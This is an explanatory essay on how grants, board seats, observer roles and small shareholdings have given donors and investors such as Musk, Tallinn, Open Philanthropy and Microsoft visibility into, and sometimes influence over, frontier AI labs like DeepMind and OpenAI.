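# Grants, board seats and small investments as ways to see inside frontier AI labs

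## How can a grant, a seat or a share let an outsider see into an AI lab?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (an independent London start-up until Google bought it). Since about 2011, a small number of donors and investors who fear that advanced AI could do great harm have put money into these companies or taken seats on their boards. Their motives were mixed, but a recurring one was to get close enough to a lab that they might learn what it was building and might be able to change it.

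The main documented cases are DeepMind's early investors, Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the outside members of OpenAI's board, and the safety-minded investors in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. To judge these cases, we need to separate visibility, which is knowledge of non-public facts about a lab, from influence, which is a change in what the lab does that would not have happened without the outsider. Influence is hard to prove because a lab may do what a funder wanted for its own reasons.

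### What outsiders cannot see

A company listed on a stock exchange must publish regular reports. OpenAI and Anthropic grew up as private companies with no such obligation, and what outsiders most want to know about them, such as how they train their models, is also information a rival would pay for. Even the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, found gaps in the public information when its staff examined the big technology companies' investments in the two labs. In January 2024 it ordered the companies to hand over documents. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), was published with many passages blacked out. More than five years after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, FTC staff still knew of no public disclosure of the form its ownership took.

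An outsider might want to see four different things in an AI lab, and can have a good view of one without seeing any of the others.

A lab's plans include which model it will train next, how much computing power it has ordered and when it hopes to release the model. Unreleased models are existing systems that the public cannot use, and this category also covers the results of tests on them. Some are never released. OpenAI (2025), describing its contract with Microsoft, refers to models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Board-level decisions include appointing and removing the chief executive, restructuring the company and approving its largest deals. Incidents are things that have gone wrong, such as a theft of model files, a model behaving dangerously in a test, or a skipped safety review.

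Different people in a company know these facts. Researchers know what a new model can do weeks before the directors hear about it, and directors may know that the chief executive is about to go when nobody else does. Incidents are the hardest to learn about, because the people who know about them may have reason to keep quiet. Even senior staff may be misinformed. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If that account is right, a funder who relied on friendly conversations with her could have come away with a false belief that she sincerely held.

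### The reasoning behind the money

The case for paying to get close to a lab has three steps. Money buys a relationship with the people who run the lab. That relationship gives the funder information that the public lacks. The funder can then use this information to influence the lab, because a person who hears of a decision early can object to it, propose something else, or withdraw support.

A donor may not get much of a relationship with a lab in return for money. A young lab will return the calls of a donor who covers a large part of its budget, but the same sum can become trivial within a few years. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early days, and Microsoft later put in about $13 billion, some 340 times as much. Once a donor has paid the whole sum and promised no more, they can rely only on the lab's gratitude.

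A relationship with a lab may give an outsider no information, or the wrong kind. Executives choose what to mention over dinner, and a contract may entitle the funder to financial accounts but to nothing about models. The outsider also usually cannot tell a full briefing from a partial one, so hearing no bad news is weak evidence that there is none, unless somebody at the lab had a duty to pass it on.

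Information may also fail to produce influence. The funder may have promised to keep it secret, may have no vote, or may learn of a decision after it has taken effect. The lab's leaders may also listen and disagree. If each of the three steps worked half the time, independently of the others, all three would work one time in eight. The real odds are unknown, but a funder who is confident about each step can still overestimate the chance that all three will work.

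The reasoning is still defensible. A funder with no tie to a lab learns only what the lab publishes, and a modest chance of early warning could be very valuable if the stakes are as high as these funders believe. That chance depends heavily on whether the funder has made a grant, holds a board seat or owns a share.

### Grants, seats and advice

A general-support grant is a donation that the recipient may spend on any of its work. On its own it entitles the donor to learn nothing. US charities file annual returns that anyone can read, and beyond those a donor depends on goodwill or on side terms agreed at the time of the gift. Musk told a jury in 2026 that he had given OpenAI "essentially free funding", as Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, reported, and the phrase suits the instrument well enough: a gift brings no shares and no vote. (Musk was also a co-founder,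 so the donations were never his only way in.)

A restricted grant pays for a named project and usually obliges the recipient to report its spending and results. This gives the donor a clear but narrow view of the lab. If a foundation pays a lab to study how to detect deception in language models, the reports will cover that study but not the lab's next big training run. The donor can generally enforce the duty to report only by withholding the next instalment, so the duty has most force while there is still money to pay.

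A director is a voting member of a company's or nonprofit's board, with legal duties to that organisation. A board seat gives the broadest view of all the instruments. FTC staff list a board's usual work as strategic oversight, planning, budget approval and fundraising, legal compliance, and decisions on significant corporate changes. A director doing that work should see a lab's plans at least in outline and its board-level decisions as they happen. A director may not hear about unreleased models or incidents, though, because the board meets only periodically and reads what executives give it. A director can ask for more, and an executive who misleads a director takes a serious risk, but the director has to know what to ask about.

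A board observer may attend meetings and read board papers but has no vote. A contract sets the details, and NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) is a good guide to the usual terms. It is a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association, the US trade body for firms that buy shares in young private companies. Under its terms, the company invites the investor's representative to every board meeting and sends them the same notices, minutes and other materials that directors receive. But the company may withhold papers or ask the observer to leave the room if access would be reasonably likely to disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information, weaken the confidentiality of legal advice, or put the company at a competitive disadvantage. It may also exclude the observer from an item on which the observer or the investor may have a conflict of interest. According to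 the law firm Nixon Peabody, the October 2025 revision widened the grounds concerning competitive harm and conflicts.

Most investors can accept these exceptions because their aim is to protect their money. But the exceptions tend to cover what a funder worried about dangerous AI most needs to know. An unreleased model's abilities are almost by definition a trade secret, and discussion of a serious incident is likely to involve legal advice.

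An advisory role is less formal than any board seat and entitles the holder to very little. An adviser gives opinions when somebody at the lab asks and sees whatever that person thinks is relevant, commonly after signing a confidentiality agreement. An adviser who talks to researchers every week might still learn more about unreleased models than a director does, but might lose that access as soon as the lab stops calling.

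### Shares and information rights

What a shareholder is entitled to know about a company depends mostly on information rights, which are separate contract terms that oblige the company to send an investor specified reports or notices. The shares themselves give part-ownership and, if they are voting shares, a vote in electing directors and approving certain major decisions.

Many venture deals follow the NVCA templates, so the model agreement gives a rough idea of who gets these rights. It reserves them for a "Major Investor", who must hold at least a stated number of shares, and leaves the number blank for the parties to negotiate. In a note, the drafters advise setting it high enough to avoid burdening the company but low enough to include investors who really need the information. One option they mention is the number of shares held by the smallest venture capital firm in the deal.

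There is little evidence on actual figures. *Pro Rata Rights*, by the start-up adviser Rutan, puts the typical minimum at $100,000 to $250,000 in a company's first (seed) round of fundraising, $250,000 to $1 million in the next round, and $500,000 to $2 million later on. These are rules of thumb for ordinary start-ups. A lab raising billions of dollars has good reason to set a far higher minimum, because the clause is meant to limit how many investors qualify, as the advice to founders in Holloway's *Major Investor Clause* makes plain. Someone who invested $50,000 in a lab out of concern for safety would fall below even Rutan's lowest figure.

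An investor who meets the threshold receives annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days, a quarterly count of shares and options, and the annual budget once the board has approved it. Monthly accounts are optional. The budget is probably the most useful of these for guessing the lab's plans. Computing power is among a frontier lab's largest expenses, and a jump in planned spending on it suggests a bigger training run, though not what the resulting model will be able to do.

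Major investors also get a right of inspection, which lets them visit the premises, examine the books and discuss the company's affairs with its officers during business hours. The company can refuse access to anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential information. It also has no obligation to create new material, so an investor could not use this right to make the company write an assessment of a model's dangers.

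Investors below the bar get much less information. On request, at most once a quarter, they can get a statement of how many shares exist, which lets them work out what fraction they own. Signing the NVCA form also leaves them with less power to look inside the company than they would have by default. The form assumes Delaware law, and Section 220 of that state's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. Every investor who signs the form irrevocably waives that right until the company's shares reach the stock market.

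A funder that takes a board seat at one lab could lose its information rights at another. The model agreement lets a company deny information to competitors. It exempts financial investors from that label only if they own less than 20% of any competitor and have no right to name a director there.

The table compares the usual terms of each instrument on the four kinds of visibility. A funder with enough bargaining power can negotiate for more.

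| Instrument | Plans | Unreleased models | Board-level decisions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-support grant | No entitlement | No entitlement | No entitlement | No entitlement |
| Restricted grant | The funded project only | Only if the project involves them | No entitlement | Only within the project |
| Director's seat | Yes, in outline | If management reports or the director asks | Yes, with a vote | If management reports or the director asks |
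| Observer seat | Board papers, with exceptions | Company may withhold | Attends, but company may exclude | Company may withhold |
| Advisory role | At the lab's choice | At the lab's choice | At the lab's choice | At the lab's choice |
| Voting shares alone | No entitlement | No entitlement | Matters that need a shareholder vote | No entitlement |
| Non-voting shares alone | No entitlement | No entitlement | Little or none | No entitlement |
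| Information rights | Budget and accounts | No entitlement | Little or none | Only as they affect the accounts |

### Knowing something without being able to repeat it

Suppose a director learns that an unreleased model has failed an important safety test. The director can question the executives, press for more testing, vote against a release or resign. But directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the organisation, which includes keeping its confidences. Telling a journalist or a rival lab about the result would ordinarily breach that duty, and so would telling a funder, even one who arranged the seat to learn about such things.

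OpenAI's case is slightly more complicated because its charter says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). That line states only whom the company should serve and doesn't give directors permission to share its secrets. A director could try to argue from it that humanity's interest sometimes requires disclosure, but relying on that argument would be a considerable legal risk.

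Contracts put investors and observers in much the same position. Under the NVCA form, an investor must keep the company's confidential information secret and must not "use for any purpose" what it learns, except to monitor the investment or make decisions about it. Because the form limits use as well as disclosure, an investor who worked out a lab's plans from its budget could not properly draw on that knowledge to advise a government, even without revealing any figures. The investor may disclose the information to its lawyers, accountants and affiliates, to prospective buyers of the shares who accept the same terms, and when the law compels it, in which case the investor must promptly warn the company.

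Money can therefore lead to influence even for someone who never says anything in public, provided they have some power inside the lab. A director can vote, and an investor can decline to put in more money, which the confidentiality clause allows. An observer or adviser can only persuade. None of them can readily tell governments, other researchers or the public what they learn, so their reassurances are hard to assess. If a funder with confidential access announces that a lab is behaving responsibly, nobody else can inspect the evidence, and the funder may not be free to describe it.

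### What the largest investors got

The big cloud-computing companies have probably bought more access to AI labs than any other outsiders. They rent out the data centres in which labs train and run their models, and three of them are also major investors. According to public reports tallied by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The staff studied those three partnerships using documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. They anonymised their findings to protect commercial secrets, so they often write that "at least one" partnership had some feature without saying which.

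The staff found governance rights of varying strength. At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a chance to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff thought such rights might let the cloud companies influence the labs, but added that companies had used them to different extents and that their potential effect on daily operations varied. The finding is modest given the size of the investments. The value of a right to notice also depends on how "important decision" is defined, and the public version leaves that definition out.

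The technical access was far more extensive. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Under at least one arrangement, employees of one company could join teams at the other and work there most of the time. One company described these embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". A donor is unlikely to get a comparable view of a lab's plans.

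Investors learned the most through the commercial side of these deals, which included engineers from the investor and the lab solving problems together, joint work on chips, and the sale of the lab's models on the investor's cloud platform. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press coverage that the FTC staff cite, so voting power does not explain their access. A philanthropist who bought the same kind of shares but had no data centre to offer would have got little of this information.

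The same access also worried the labs. All three cloud companies build their own AI models, and one document in the study described a risk that they would end up "cloning" their partners' research. A funder with no competing product might therefore seem safer to share information with, though it also has less to offer in return.

The study is poor evidence of whether the cloud companies heard about safety incidents. The FTC was studying competition and requested information about strategy, products, pricing and staffing, so the absence of incidents from the findings doesn't suggest that the partners withheld them from each other.

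### Microsoft and OpenAI's board

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI shows that an investor can have much more of one kind of visibility into a lab than another. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by November 2023. It knew OpenAI's technology well. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that month that if OpenAI vanished overnight, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". FTC staff quote the remark as a sign of how much the partnership had given Microsoft.

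Yet Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no useful warning when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public announcement, according to an Axios report cited in *Sam Altman sacking from OpenAI* (Das, 2023). *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, the biggest OpenAI investor, was blindsided* (Singh, 2023) gives the interval as 20 minutes, citing an account in *The New Yorker*. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had known nothing beforehand and had been "pretty surprised, to say the least". He said that conversations with board members afterwards had produced no clear answers about their reasons.

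The board had not broken any promise by keeping quiet. As Jones explained at the time, none of OpenAI's six directors held a financial stake in the company, its investors had no power at board level, and the directors had no obligation to notify them. Reid Hoffman had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft for more than three years, but he left OpenAI's board in March 2023, eight months before the dismissal. If he had stayed, warning Microsoft would have conflicted with his duty of confidence to OpenAI.

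This is strong evidence that money alone does not give an investor a view of board-level decisions, but it may not apply to every lab, because OpenAI's founders had set up a board that did not answer to investors. At a conventional start-up, an investor of Microsoft's size would normally have had a seat on the board.

What followed doesn't fit the funders' chain well, because Microsoft had influence without having had the information. It announced that it would hire Altman to lead an in-house AI lab. Nadella told an interviewer that "Surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would make sure OpenAI's governance changed. Within days Altman was back as chief executive. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* reports that Microsoft played an important part behind the scenes in both his return and the changes to the board. Jurors in 2026 saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman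 discussed who the new directors might be. OpenAI's employees and other shareholders were also pressing for Altman's return, so nobody can say how much Microsoft contributed to the outcome. Its leverage came from being able to employ the people who were threatening to leave and supply the computers they needed, neither of which a small donor can do.

OpenAI then announced that its reconstituted board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft. Microsoft gave up the seat about eight months later, in July 2024, with immediate effect. It wrote to OpenAI that the role had "provided insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence" and that it was now confident in OpenAI's direction.

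Competition law is another likely reason. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's*, notes that regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining ties between large technology companies and AI labs. An observer at board meetings made the tie look closer. Meyer also printed a letter from the retired chair of a public company, who doubted that a board could hold candid discussions with customers or large shareholders sitting in. OpenAI had reportedly been about to give Apple an observer as well, which would have put two competitors in the room. It decided instead to have no observers, and promised a "new approach to informing and engaging" its main partners and investors, with regular meetings. Microsoft would still receive information, but at meetings OpenAI convened rather than at the board meetings where directors made decisions.

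Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology did not depend on a board seat. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% and kept rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, including models meant only for internal use. Those research rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. They are the clearest known example of an investor with a contractual claim on a lab's unreleased work, though a right to use something is a little different from a right to hear about it promptly. The two companies amended the deal in April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the announcement does not mention the research methods.

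## What did DeepMind's early investors see, and did it change anything?

DeepMind was the first of today's frontier labs to take money from people who feared what it was trying to build. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. Few investors took that goal seriously at the time, but the venture capitalist Peter Thiel did. He met Hassabis through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had spent years warning that such machines could destroy humanity. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, as Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) recount in *Ego, fear and money*.

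Thiel said in 2009 that he worried superhuman AI would take too long to arrive, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. He wasn't trying to keep watch on anyone. The two investors who were, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, bought in later.

### Why Musk and Tallinn invested

Musk met Hassabis in about 2012 at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and Metz and colleagues write that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of the technology. Press accounts usually put his stake at $5 million.

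In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that the return was not why he had bought shares in DeepMind and Vicarious, another AI company. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he said (quoted in Weiss, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He gave *Vanity Fair* the same reason three years later, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). Both statements are Musk's own account, given after Google had bought DeepMind and he had taken his profit. They are still plausible, because Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run and broke it for DeepMind.

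Vicarious was a Californian start-up that also hoped to build human-like AI. Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher invested alongside Musk in its $40 million funding round, and InvestorPlace's *Vicarious* described the company as "super-secret". A shareholder's view should be most useful at a company that secretive, but Musk does not seem to have said publicly what he learned there. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022.

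Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, already believed AI was dangerous when he invested in DeepMind. By his own account, his investment fund skipped DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended with about 1% of the company. At the price Google paid, that would have been worth about $6 million. He told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that he invests in AI companies to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care". He also said he keeps his stakes small because he doesn't want to speed the companies up.

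Those two aims conflict, because a stake too small to speed a company up will not displace many other investors or buy much influence. But Tallinn had more than his 1% stake. A biographical note for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020) calls him a "former investor director" of DeepMind, which means a board member nominated by the investors, with the same vote and duties as any other director.

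### What the two men learned

Musk told *Vanity Fair* that his investment had let him see that AI was improving much faster than most people realised. The public could not have seen this in 2012, when DeepMind was teaching a program to play old Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders without telling it how. But the company published those results in December 2013, so an investor probably knew about them only months before everyone else. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had seen a demonstration without owning any shares.

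The warning that seems to have affected Musk most cost him nothing, because Hassabis gave it over lunch before Musk had invested in DeepMind. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first sparked both men's fears. But according to Metz and colleagues, Musk's fear came slightly before his investment and helped cause it.

Kahn's version is wrong by several years for Tallinn. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* traces Tallinn's worry to 2007, when he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays. He then wrote a program to put more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's articles and posts in order, and spent most of a year reading them. Tallinn recalls that the two met in 2009, and he gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, all before DeepMind existed.

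In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, with close to $200,000 of his own money, and he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making organisation. He held the beliefs that led him to do so before he saw inside DeepMind, and he would quite likely have co-founded both without ever owning a share in the company.

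Tallinn does report learning Hassabis's strategy. In an April 2026 interview with Hsu, he said that for a while Hassabis had planned to build a comfortable lead over every other AI developer, stop at some point, and use the lead to make the technology safer. Outsiders would most want to know about this sort of long-range plan because it would affect how they should treat DeepMind. If the plan was sound, a worried donor should have helped DeepMind stay ahead and discouraged anyone from starting a rival.

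It is hard to say how much Tallinn's investment contributed to his knowledge of the plan, because he has known Hassabis since about 2011 and could have heard of it as a friend. He is also the only source for this account, which he gave after the plan had failed.

### What the sale did to their access

By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against misuse of its technology. But large companies had begun to pay enormous sums for AI researchers, and he decided he had to sell. He spent much of 2013 negotiating, and Google completed the purchase in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, while Metz and colleagues say Google offered $650 million.

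Musk learned of DeepMind's planned sale to Google in time to object. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, he tried to raise money for a rival bid and told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway. Of the episodes in Musk's time as a shareholder, this comes closest to a test of the funders' reasoning. He knew about the most important decision DeepMind had yet made before it was final, but he could not change it.

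Under any ordinary shareholder agreement, Tallinn could hardly have blocked the sale with his 1% stake either. DeepMind's terms are not public, but start-up investors usually agree in advance to sell if the holders of most of the shares accept a bid. If he was still a director in 2013, he would have taken part in the board's discussions of the sale and had one vote.

Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000%, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into roughly £70 million. In exchange, they gave up every formal claim on information. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder ("Mr. Musk was out," as Metz and colleagues put it), so no other investor had a director on the board or received shareholder reports.

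From then on, what Musk and Tallinn knew about DeepMind depended on invitations and friendships. In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu he was "pretty sure" that Hassabis put much of his effort into navigating Google's internal politics. That sounds like a friend's informed guess about something a director would have known.

If a lab succeeds, a larger company may well buy it, ending a small investor's rights at about the time the lab gets the money and computers to do something dangerous. DeepMind's most famous early result came two years after Musk and Tallinn had sold their shares, when its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players.

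### The ethics board

DeepMind's founders sold to Google on the conditions that nobody could use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it built. Facebook had offered them more money but refused the conditions, and their turning it down is good evidence that they meant them. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for the board, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. None of these accounts attributes either condition to an investor. Tallinn or Musk may have encouraged the founders in private, but the founders came from the same circle of people worried about AI and had their own reasons for wanting the conditions.

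The board first met on 14 August 2015, some 19 months after the sale, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind describe its plans. Musk, who no longer held shares, therefore regained some visibility into the company as its guest. Google and DeepMind did not publish the members' names. The accounts of this meeting do not describe a second one.

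In 2019 Hodson revealed that Google and DeepMind had also signed a contract in the year before the sale, an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that senior barristers in London had drawn up. According to a person familiar with the deal, the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, and prevented Google from taking it over on its own. The source thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

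If the description is accurate, the founders had won a remarkable concession from a company that owned all of theirs. But even in outline, the agreement had weaknesses. The board's control applied to AGI, so it might have had nothing to control for decades, and somebody would have to decide that AGI had arrived. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. If so, it was not independent of the company it was supposed to oversee. Because the members were anonymous and the contract was secret, no outsider could check whether the board was meeting or what it was seeing.

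DeepMind tried a much more open arrangement for its work with British hospitals. In 2016 Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from health care and technology to oversee DeepMind Health, which handled patients' records. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken suspected the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak freely in public.

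Both men had a point. Unlike directors, the panel's members could speak freely but had no vote, so they could not hold the company to its promises. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

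### Military use and the search for independence

The hospital episode suggested that the founders had less control over DeepMind than the secret agreement implied. For years DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more autonomy, but in April 2021 they told staff that Google had called off the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. Hassabis runs the combined organisation, Google DeepMind, which now builds Google's main commercial models. Neither company has explained publicly how the merger affected the Ethics Board's authority.

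Hassabis did have some protection that didn't come from a contract. Hodson argued that many researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, and that Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's employees gave Altman similar protection in 2023. DeepMind's early investors had no comparable leverage.

The limit on military use has fared worse than the founders hoped. Google and DeepMind have not published its wording, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken it. Google separately pledged in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025 in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. In December 2025 the US defence department began offering its staff Google DeepMind's Gemini model through an internal platform. Metz and colleagues describe the founders' condition as being that "no DeepMind technology" could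 serve military purposes, which on a plain reading would rule this out. However, the terms agreed in 2014 may not cover office work on a military network.

The founders could perhaps have tried to enforce the condition, or could have resigned over it. The former investors had no standing to object, because they no longer held shares and had no contract with Google.

### The lab Musk started instead

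DeepMind seems to have done nothing differently because Musk or Tallinn owned part of it, and Tallinn doesn't claim that it did. He told Hsu in 2026 that he can't make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do, and Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he came to think his investing had failed. He may still have had small effects that nobody recorded, because a director's private advice leaves few traces.

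Musk's investment probably had a large effect outside the company. Metz and colleagues write that he co-founded OpenAI, DeepMind's first serious rival, because he thought Page was dangerously complacent about AI and because he was angry at losing DeepMind. He and Page had argued about AI's dangers at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The ethics board met about a month later, and OpenAI launched that December with Musk as co-chair and Hoffman among its funders. The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* reports that evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that Musk and others at the top of OpenAI constantly feared Hassabis.

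At the meeting, DeepMind described its plans to two people who were backing a competitor within four months. The meeting may not have prompted their decision. Within weeks of the birthday party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers to discuss a new lab, and the idea may already have been well advanced. Still, Musk had got close to DeepMind to watch it, disliked what he saw, and found he could not change it from the inside.

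According to Tallinn, the creation of OpenAI also ruined Hassabis's plan to build a lead and then use the extra time for safety. Researchers and ideas move easily between labs, and once several labs were close together, any lab that stopped would drop out of the race. If he is right, an investment that Musk made out of fear of AI helped undo one of the few plans anyone had for slowing down.

That may give Musk too much of the blame. The plan also required Google to let DeepMind stop, and its rivals to stay behind for years. When Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services in late 2012, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese internet company Baidu and DeepMind all bid, and the price reached $44 million. Companies were already bidding that much for the same researchers, so Hassabis could easily have lost his lead even without Musk.

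## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI buy?

In 2017, just over a year after Musk and others launched OpenAI, Open Philanthropy agreed to give it $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

The board seat gave Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's leader, access that a general-support grant does not provide. Tallinn seems to have had a similar seat at DeepMind, but his came with shares, and Google's purchase of the company ended the shareholders' rights. OpenAI was purely a nonprofit at the time and had no shares to buy, so a takeover could not have ended Karnofsky's access in the same way.

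### Why Karnofsky wanted a seat

Karnofsky first became known for co-founding GiveWell, which recommends charities, many of them working on global health and poverty. In 2014 he said he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but not how to do good by trying to shape the far future. He changed his mind partly because he kept studying the risks from AI and partly because the technology began to advance quickly.

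Karnofsky discussed the purpose of the OpenAI grant with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2023, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Patel said Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to have its own director at OpenAI for a few years, who could help with governance while the organisation was young. Karnofsky added that much of the point was to take part in early decisions, and not just to boost OpenAI. Musk had said he wanted to keep an eye on DeepMind, whereas Karnofsky's stated aim was to influence how OpenAI was run, and he would learn about it along the way.

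He partly explained this interest in governance much later, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. In about 2020 he had been "kind of desperate for things that seemed kind of solid", because most other attempts to reduce AI risk were achieving little, and some might have been doing harm. Governance appealed to him because it is hard to undo. If a company starts with a structure that lets it put safety ahead of profit, its later leaders may be stuck with it. He was talking about unusual corporate structures in general and didn't mention his own seat at this point, but the argument applies well to a seat on a young organisation's board, since its first directors may write rules that last for decades.

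By 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and was less positive about such structures, though he did not think they were useless. He had seen that they could go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash.

The grant was also a gamble, and Open Philanthropy expected most of its gambles to fail. Karnofsky told Patel that his job was to find ten things to try and let nine of them fail embarrassingly, hoping that one would succeed well enough to make up for the rest. By that standard, even if the board seat achieved nothing, that would not prove the grant was a mistake when Open Philanthropy made it. We also can't infer much about Open Philanthropy's confidence from the size of the grant.

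### How OpenAI came to offer it

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, described the negotiations as relaxed in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. He recalled that Altman had not been trying to sell a seat to close a deal, and summed up Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?", with no hard feelings if the answer was no. He also thought OpenAI had given up little by offering the seat, because start-ups normally offer seats to their major early investors.

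Another forum user had argued the opposite, that OpenAI must have needed the money and had no better offer, because a board seat seemed a lot to give up. Moskovitz was in a much better position to know, although he was defending his own grant. If he is right, the friendly start probably helped Karnofsky get the founders to listen to him. But a funder that joins by invitation may not bother to write down what happens when its representative leaves, and this became important in 2021.

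### One vote on a growing board

Karnofsky's formal power was greatest near the beginning. In February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk was leaving the board, which left Karnofsky and three of OpenAI's co-founders: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The three could outvote him when they agreed, but he could block a motion by persuading just one of them, because a tied motion fails under ordinary majority voting.

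The board then grew. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists eight directors from OpenAI's tax filing for 2020: the original four plus Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, became the ninth in May 2021. With all nine voting, Karnofsky needed four allies to stop a proposal, whereas on the original board he had needed only one founder. Some of the new directors may have shared his concerns, so his chance of winning a vote may not have fallen as fast as his share of the votes.

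OpenAI was also broadening its funding. In February 2018 it announced several new donors, including Tallinn, and said Hoffman was greatly increasing his contribution. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was still one of the larger gifts, nearly as much as Musk's total of about $38 million. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 33 times the grant, and OpenAI can't have worried much about losing Open Philanthropy's money after that.

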